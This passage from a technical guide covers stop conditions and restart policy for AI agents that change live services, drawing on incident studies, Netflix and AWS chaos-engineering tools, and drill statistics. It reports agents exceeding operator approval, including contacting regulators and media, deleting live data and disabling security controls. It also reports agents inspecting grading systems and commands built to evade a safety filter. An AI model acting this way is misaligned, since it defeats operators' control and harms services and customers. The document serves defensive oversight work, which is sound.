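A rollback can also remove changes the operator wants to keep. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI agents submit dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to the last good version may undo bug fixes and security patches made since. They prefer to switch off only the faulty feature. For the checkout service, this would mean restoring the old waiting time for the payment provider and leaving the rest of the configuration alone.

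Compensation requires knowing what happened, and a stop can make this harder to find out. If the gateway closes just after the agent sends a charge, the agent may never learn whether the charge went through.

UndoBench, the test by Sah and colleagues that showed how often simple retries duplicate a change, was built for this kind of uncertainty. It runs each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, and counts a failed recovery only if the agent could do the task without the fault. Programs check the final state and the record of every change, so an agent that reaches the right final state but charges somebody twice still fails.

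The researchers ran Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four tasks, with the fault occurring at three different moments. The table shows how often the agents recovered.

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, with the confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a unique key on each command | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

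A plain retry is as good as the alternatives if nothing has changed yet, but checking first is much better once the change is complete. Almost no approach works when the change is only partly done.

Checking first always let the agent recover from a partway fault in one of the four tasks, but never in the other three. In the task where it worked, the agent was deploying a new version of a service, and the check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to switch traffic to it. One of the other three was a database migration in which the half-created table didn't match the database's own records. In another, Git had left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The agent therefore needs both to see what went wrong and to have a permitted way to repair it.

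Unique keys did poorly mainly because few servers checked them. When Sah and colleagues made the servers in all 12 test tasks check them, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97% and duplicates disappeared. Making servers check keys is probably the most worthwhile preparation an operator can make, at least for systems it controls.

These figures warrant caution because the services were simulated, each run had only one fault, and the researchers added the check-first method after the main study. They list faults during compensation as a category but haven't tested them, so the study provides no evidence on how often an agent would refund a customer twice.

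The results suggest that an operator's gateway should attach a key to each change and record the change before sending it. After a halt, a person or program can compare that record with the affected systems and resolve each unknown outcome. Until then, nothing should retry changes automatically, including any command queue the agent left behind.

### How often anything stops in practice

Two studies have examined real incidents. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 reports, published between January 2025 and September 2026, of agents that exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. Each had to have a primary source, such as the developer's own report. Bouke recorded whether the agent stopped or asked for help on its own, and these judgements were checked in a second, blind reading of all 22 reports.

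In 13 of the incidents the agent carried on, and five reports don't record whether it did. In one of the remaining four, Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions during an evaluation once it recognised that its targets were real. In another, an Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it realised that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its exercise. In the third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and it then tried to give up seven more times. In the fourth, the agent contacted regulators and the media, which its operator hadn't approved either.

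The failed abort is the most useful of these for anyone building a stop mechanism, because the agent tried to stop and the system around it prevented it from doing so.

Bouke also gives a formula for how the danger grows with repeated attempts. Suppose the task is impossible, and on each attempt the agent has a chance e of causing harm outside its limits and a chance g of stopping by itself. After K attempts,

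chance of harm = e ÷ (e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K]

If e is 1% and g is 4%, the chance of harm levels off at 20%, and a limit of ten attempts cuts it to 8%. If the agent never gives up, harm is eventually certain, but the same limit keeps the chance below 10%. At least six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that couldn't be completed within the rules. A cap on retries takes little effort to add and doesn't depend on detecting damage, so it is sensible to use one alongside a stop condition.

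These reports provide little evidence about ordinary business use, because only one of the incidents happened in deployment and the rest came from tests, evaluations and training. Incidents also tend to become public because an agent failed to stop, so the share of agents that carried on is probably higher in these reports than in practice.

Perez's study is much larger but mostly concerns other kinds of AI. It began with 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Automatic technical cutoffs stopped the system in only 32 of the other 241, and companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

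Two language models, Claude and Codex, coded every incident separately, and Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed in advance. The models' codes for what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of cases. This figure overstates their reliability, because most incidents had no stop and the codes would often have matched by chance. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the codes matched and changed the coding of five.

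Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. About 32% of these were stopped, compared with 18% for systems that weren't agents at all. But 81 of the 120 caused physical harm, and many involved self-driving cars or robots. The 80% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often people stop a software agent with write access. Quick, successful stops are also less likely to be recorded in such a database.

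One of Perez's findings does seem relevant. Where a stop was possible but missing, the gap for most AI systems was usually legal authority, but for agents it was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 were software agents, so this is weak evidence about them.

### Who may restart the agent

Operators have little legal guidance on restarting an agent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations must suspend their use of such systems in some circumstances. An agent that edits an online shop's configuration would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

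Aviation has a better model. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order had no end date, and lifting it depended on proof that the danger had gone, not on completion of the accident investigation. The regulator allowed flights again in November 2020, but each aircraft first had to undergo specified corrections.

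The agent shouldn't be able to restart itself after doing damage, and neither should a timer, which is how an ordinary software circuit breaker resets. An operator could divide the authority like this:

| Why the agent stopped | Who may restart it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry was lost | The monitoring system, automatically | Normal readings for several minutes, covering the gap if possible |
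| A false stop | The engineer on call | Another cause that explains the damage, such as an outage at the payment provider |
| Damage that someone has repaired | The owner of the damaged service | Unknown outcomes settled, the fault fixed, and the task repeated safely on a test copy |
| Permanent damage or interference with monitoring | A senior person who doesn't depend on the agent's work | All of the above, reduced permissions, and a successful test of the stop itself |

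The owner of the damaged service is a better judge of when to resume than the owner of the agent, who has work waiting and will be tempted to restart early. OpenAI's early restart of its evaluations before the Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the risk of restarting early.

Repeating the task without error on a test copy is good evidence only against frequent faults. An agent that makes the same mistake in 30% of runs has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing 20 clean runs, but an agent that makes it in 5% of runs has more than a 1 in 3 chance. For a rare fault, the operator should block the harmful action at the gateway, for example by rejecting any waiting time below a set minimum.

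Starting a new session is usually safer than resuming a paused agent that did damage, because the old agent still has its plan in memory and its next step may be to make the same edit again. The new session should receive a short account of what happened and what is now off limits. This problem doesn't arise after a telemetry failure, so the agent can continue where it left off, as Metere's agents did.

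The restarted agent should get its permissions back in stages, and Google's levels are a sensible model. Google's agents start at L2, where a person approves each change, and reach L3 only after a sustained record of success on incidents that experts have checked. The checkout agent could begin with read-only access, then make approved edits on 5% of the servers, and only later work alone. If it triggers another justified stop along the way, it should go back to read-only access, and the next restart should need approval from someone more senior.

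## What chaos engineering teaches, and how to test a stop condition

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a running system to find out whether it can withstand them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, which injected failures into the company's live service. Engineers who do this need a way to end an experiment that hurts customers, so they have already built something close to a damage-based stop condition. Their methods are also a good way to test one.

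### The order of work

Netflix engineers describe the method in a book published by O'Reilly. One of their examples is the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. People should still be able to play videos when it fails, and an experiment to check this would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the steady state. Netflix counts how many videos start playing each second. The count follows a regular daily pattern, so engineers compare it with the same time a week earlier.
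2. Predict the result, which here is that a failure of bookmarks won't change the count. *Chaos Engineering* (2017) advises engineers to then try to disprove the prediction.
3. Limit the blast radius, for example to 1% of users.
4. Fix the abort rule. The book's example is to abort when 5% or more of requests fail.
5. Run the experiment and compare the affected users with a control group.
6. Include more users only if the prediction held.

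The book describes widening an experiment in stages. The experiment starts with a few devices, then affects a small share of traffic spread across all the servers, then concentrates that share on a few servers, and finally includes everyone. Concentrating the failures exposes faults, such as a server running out of connections, that appear only when one machine has many failures at once.

Failures in some of Netflix's experiments still cascaded from one service to another and affected more users than intended, so engineers had to make emergency stops. An experiment therefore needs an abort rule even when its blast radius is limited.

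The 5% limit would be far too loose for an agent. On the checkout service, it equals a burn rate of 50, and it would never fire on the edit that makes 2% of payments fail. Engineers can tolerate a loose limit in a short experiment because they chose the fault and are watching it.

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the field, found that some chaos engineers prefer to experiment on a copy of the system, while others see little point in testing anywhere but production. The review favours production if engineers can control the fault. It also advises running experiments at off-peak hours, when they affect fewer users. Netflix instead runs them when its engineers are at work. Netflix's rule seems better for testing a stop condition, because a quiet service takes longer to show damage and fewer engineers are around if the stop fails.

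### AWS Fault Injection Service

AWS's tool for running these experiments, Fault Injection Service (FIS), also uses the term "stop condition". An engineer defines the steady state, creates an alarm for departures from it and attaches the alarm to the experiment. When the alarm fires, FIS stops the experiment and removes the faults, according to AWS (2024).

A stopped experiment can't resume, but AWS lets engineers start a new one from the same template. In 2024 AWS added a "safety lever", which stops every experiment in an account within one region and blocks new ones until somebody disengages it. A stop condition for agents also needs to stop running sessions and block new ones, because a new session could otherwise repeat the damage.

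FIS also cleans up before an experiment stops by completing any outstanding "post actions", according to AWS's *Stop an experiment*. Engineers can prepare these steps because they know what the experiment will do, but an agent's operator can prepare them only for the kinds of change the operator expects.

AWS allows a template whose stop condition is "none". That may be fine in a test copy, but a platform that gives agents write access to live services should refuse to start a session without a stop condition.

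### Netflix's ChAP

Netflix built its own system, the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes an example experiment that tests whether customers can still watch videos when the service that chooses rows of suggestions fails. For 30 minutes, 99.7% of requests go to the normal servers, 0.15% go to a control group and 0.15% go to an experiment group in which every call to that service fails. An engineer then judges the result from a dashboard.

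By 2019 ChAP could stop an experiment automatically. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigns 1% of users to each group. If the normal service runs on 180 servers, ChAP creates two extra servers for each group, with the same software and settings. All of a user's requests go to the same group, so ChAP can compare the effects on users as well as on servers.

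The main measure is again the number of videos that start playing. Netflix's standard telemetry is typically five minutes old, which is too old for an abort rule, so ChAP also uses a feed that reports successful and failed video starts and downloads in both groups every second. ChAP aborts if the harm to customers looks excessive, using a cruder test than the statistical analysis it runs afterwards. On the checkout service, a five-minute wait for data would let the faulty edit cause about 1,200 failed payments.

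ChAP has other limits:

- All current experiments together can affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.
- Experiments run only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays.
- None may run while Netflix is moving traffic out of a troubled region, because the move would disturb the comparison.

These experiments found several timeouts that engineers had set wrongly, and some services that were more important than their owners thought. In one case, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Waiting calls tied up all available threads, so the service began rejecting new work. The remedy was a shorter timeout. Basiri and colleagues don't say how many experiments ChAP ran or how often it aborted one, so their account is better evidence that the design is practical than that its abort rule is reliable.

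They report that error counts were so noisy that they had to raise the abort threshold substantially, since a single device that kept failing could make one group look bad. The measure could also miss a total failure on a rare brand of television. Including more of those televisions in the experiment would have exposed the failure, but also put more of their owners at risk.

### What carries over to agents

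Most of ChAP's design suits agents, including the comparison with a control group. Its two speeds of measurement are also worth copying, with a fast, crude measure to trigger the stop and a slower, more careful one to decide whether to extend an edit. The cap on total traffic is easy to overlook, but without it, 20 agents could each try an edit on a different 5% of customers, which would put every customer in a trial at once.

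The main difference is how much engineers know in advance.

| | Chaos experiment | An agent's harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Chosen by an engineer | Often unknown until someone investigates |
| Start | Recorded to the second | Possibly hours before any damage shows |
| Scope | A fixed share of users or servers | Anything the agent's permissions allow |
| Reversal | Stop injecting the fault | A rollback, a repair, or nothing that works |

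ChAP's faults are unusually easy to remove. ChAP labels each request from the experiment group, and the label makes a particular call fail or slow down. The fault ends when the labelling stops, but stopping an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made.

False stops also do less harm in a chaos experiment, because the engineers can rerun the test. Stopping an agent may interrupt work that somebody needed. An operator who copied ChAP's abort threshold would therefore be weighing false stops against missed damage in a way that doesn't suit agents.

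### Drills with a scripted stand-in

An operator can test a stop condition with an ordinary program that imitates a harmful agent. The program uses an agent's credentials, goes through the same gateway and carries out a known harmful action at a known time. A real agent is less suitable for the first tests because it might refuse the action or do something else.

Kaya and colleagues tested databases in this way with their 22 scripted mistakes, and two of their precautions are worth copying. They fixed the list of mistakes before the main tests, and they injected known damage to check that their detector could find it. Without that check, a drill might show no damage only because the detector is broken.

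The stand-in should make a real change. Netflix's engineers consider it too risky to deploy faulty code on purpose, so they imitate it by making calls fail. Clark and colleagues, who built the SREGym collection of failures, object that such tools produce symptoms, which end only when the tool stops. Imitated errors would test the threshold but would leave no write in the change log to trace and no edit to reverse.

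A set of drills for the checkout service might include these:

| What the stand-in does | Correct result | What the drill tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the wait for the payment provider | A halt within about two minutes | The ordinary route from signal to halt |
| Breaks payments in one small region | A halt triggered by that region's errors | Masked harm |
| Makes a harmless edit during a simulated sale | No halt | False stops |
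| Starts a second program and keeps sending changes after the halt | Both programs lose access | Enforcement |
| Blocks the error counts | A halt after three missed readings | Lost telemetry |
| Damages payments halfway through a batch of order transfers | A halt that leaves every order in a known place | The safe state |

The fourth drill matters because any stop will look effective against a stand-in that exits when told to. The stand-in should keep trying to write for several minutes after the stop, including through a second credential if a real agent could find one.

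Each drill should record whether the stop fired, how long it took, how much damage had occurred by the time access ended, and whether the system reached its safe state. The damage count should come from the stand-in's own log and the affected records, not from the monitor under test, because any harm the monitor missed would also be missing from the results.

The first drills should run in a copy of the system, and deletions of real data should be tested only there. The copy needs realistic traffic, because at one request a second the CUSUM would take more than six minutes to detect the faulty edit, instead of two seconds. Even a busy copy lacks the real system's customers, data and outside services, so success there justifies only a small live test.

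These drills test the abort rule that a chaos experiment relies on for safety, so a live drill needs a second way to end. A separate program could restore the old setting after five minutes, whether or not the stop has fired, while an engineer watches and can end the drill sooner.

Suppose the stand-in makes the faulty edit on 5% of the checkout servers. The comparison with a control group takes about 70 seconds to detect it, as before, and the other delays add 48 seconds. With one failure every five seconds, about 24 payments fail during the drill. If the stop never fires, the five-minute limit keeps the number of failed payments to about 60.

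On 1% of the servers, the same drill would cause only about 16 failed payments but take more than six minutes, so the time limit would have to be longer. Using a smaller share of servers mainly reduces the number of failures between detection and the halt, not the number the test needs.

The O'Reilly book warns that confidence in a result decays with time, because the system keeps changing. An operator should repeat the basic drills automatically every week, and after any change to the alarms, the gateway or the agent's permissions.

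### How many drills are enough

Suppose a stop condition passes 30 drills without a miss. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of passing all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 drills without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

A convenient approximation is the rule of three. With no misses in n drills,

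highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this rule to surgeons, who may otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. One miss makes a considerable difference:

| Drills | Highest plausible miss rate with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
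| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

If the operator changes the stop condition after a miss, the count should start again, because the earlier drills tested a different rule. Repeating only the failed drill until it passes would give little evidence that the new condition works.

The same arithmetic applies to delay. If the slowest of 30 stops took 130 seconds, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such stops will take no longer than that.

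Thirty drills without a miss are just enough to support the earlier assumption that the stop catches 90% of harmful sessions. Testing much stricter targets is impractical. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, argues that an agent fit for deployment should damage existing services in only about one run in 100,000. Demonstrating this would take around 300,000 runs without damage, or almost six years of ten-minute runs done one after another.

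Running 300 live drills on the checkout service would be feasible. They would cause about 7,200 failed payments, or 1.4% of one month's error budget, and take 50 hours at ten minutes each. But the calculation assumes that every drill is an independent sample of the harm agents might cause, so repeating one edit 300 times would show only that the stop condition catches that edit.

Kaya and colleagues found this problem in their own tests with live agents. They ran 432 trials on each database engine in its main configuration, but many repeated a task with slightly different wording or a different random seed. Because the repeats gave nearly the same results, the researchers put the number of independent cases at about a dozen. A dozen drills without a miss would still be compatible with a miss rate of 22%. An operator with time for 300 drills should therefore test many different faults, at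 different hours and in different parts of the system.

### Replaying healthy telemetry

Drills are an inefficient way to estimate false stops, because most agent sessions do no harm and the operator would need to run a very large number of harmless ones. Replay, which already helped to set the limit, takes less work to check it.

A month of records contains 720 one-hour sessions. If the rule never fires on any of them, the false-stop rate is probably below 0.4%. With three false stops, the upper limit on that rate would be about 1.1%, just under the 1.2% that the checkout operator could tolerate in the earlier calculation.

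These limits are too optimistic if the hours are not independent. Trouble at the payment provider one afternoon could cause four false stops in a row, while a month without trouble would cause none. The records should therefore span several months, and they should exclude any data the operator used to set the limit.

The replay should also deliver each reading when it originally arrived. Monitoring systems often fill gaps when late data arrive, so an archive can have fewer gaps than the live feed did. Without the original timing, the test would leave out gaps that might trigger a false stop.

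An operator can also add damage to the replay, for example by turning 2% of the successful payments into failures from a random moment onwards. This allows thousands of detection tests, covering every hour of the week, without harming customers. These tests check only the rule's arithmetic. Nothing retries a payment or revokes a credential in a replay, so live drills are still needed to test those steps.

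### Faults that nobody thought of

Drills cover only the faults that somebody thought to include. Netflix once used ChAP to test a service by making it return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. In a later incident, none of the service's machines appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, a fault the test had not covered.

The people who design a safeguard are likely to test it against the faults they had in mind. Kaya and colleagues tested a filter that blocked commands matching known destructive patterns. It stopped all six bulk updates in one group of tests, but they had written the filter and those tests in the same week. It stopped none of the three commands designed to get around it. Someone who hasn't seen the stop condition should therefore write some of the drills, and the people who tune the threshold shouldn't see those drills beforehand.

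Public benchmarks are another source of faults. *ReliabilityBench* injects faults into an agent's tools to test how well the agent copes. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects them into tools, models, guardrails and messages between agents, then tests whether anyone can diagnose them from telemetry, so it could help test tracing. Neither benchmark tests whether a stop limits damage to a live service.

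SREGym is more useful. It has 47 basic types of fault, which can combine with the services in its demonstration applications in 3,623 ways. Many of the faults resemble a bad write by an agent, such as a wrong network port or a faulty deployment file. One problem combines a 50-millisecond timeout with 30 retries, then briefly stresses the processor under heavy traffic. The resulting retry storm continues after the stress ends, so it would test whether an operator can recover the system when halting the agent isn't enough.

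SREGym's background noise would make a good test for false stops. It consists of two disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

SREGym's scores are less useful for this purpose because they measure whether an agent diagnoses a fault and whether the system is healthy afterwards. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), SREGym doesn't check whether a repair damaged anything else or would survive a restart. It also starts with a broken system, whereas a drill has to start with a healthy one and let the stand-in break it. SREGym hides its fault injection from the agent, so the operator would have to send the same changes through the agent's gateway to test tracing.

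*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks involving containers, virtual machines and physical servers, and looked more closely at what repairs leave behind. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well agents clean up in general.

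One of its failures, from a database task, would make a particularly good drill. Opening the database could make it discard records needed for recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations ran into this kind of problem at least once. Making an agent read-only would protect the data only if the restriction also stopped the database program from cleaning up its own files.

InfraBench also had a language model review the agents' commands after the fact. It flagged 27 of 16,511, and 22 of these were attempts to inspect the grading system. The other five included deleting live data and disabling a security control across a whole group of machines. Gao and colleagues warn that logs were missing for some runs and that unflagged commands weren't necessarily safe. The review blocked nothing, so it doesn't show how quickly a monitor could have intervened.

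Incident-Arena, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, checks for side effects more strictly. It has 20 tasks, some on software that real businesses use, and a repair fails if it changes anything outside a permitted list. Repairs did so in 448 of 3,000 trials (15%), and in 261 of those the change was in a different part of the system from the fault. Such a change might cause no errors for weeks, so a drill based on one would test whether the operator notices harm that doesn't show up in the error rate.

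Fu and colleagues also validate their tests. They measure each system while it is healthy, before any agent touches it, then confirm that a correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. A stop condition can be validated in a similar way, by confirming that a harmful edit triggers a halt and that a harmless edit to the same file doesn't.

None of these three benchmarks tests a stop condition, because they mainly score the state an agent leaves behind. An agent that breaks the checkout service for ten minutes and then repairs it could still get a perfect score. To use the faults from these benchmarks in a drill, an operator has to add a clock, a count of failed requests and a record of when the agent lost access.
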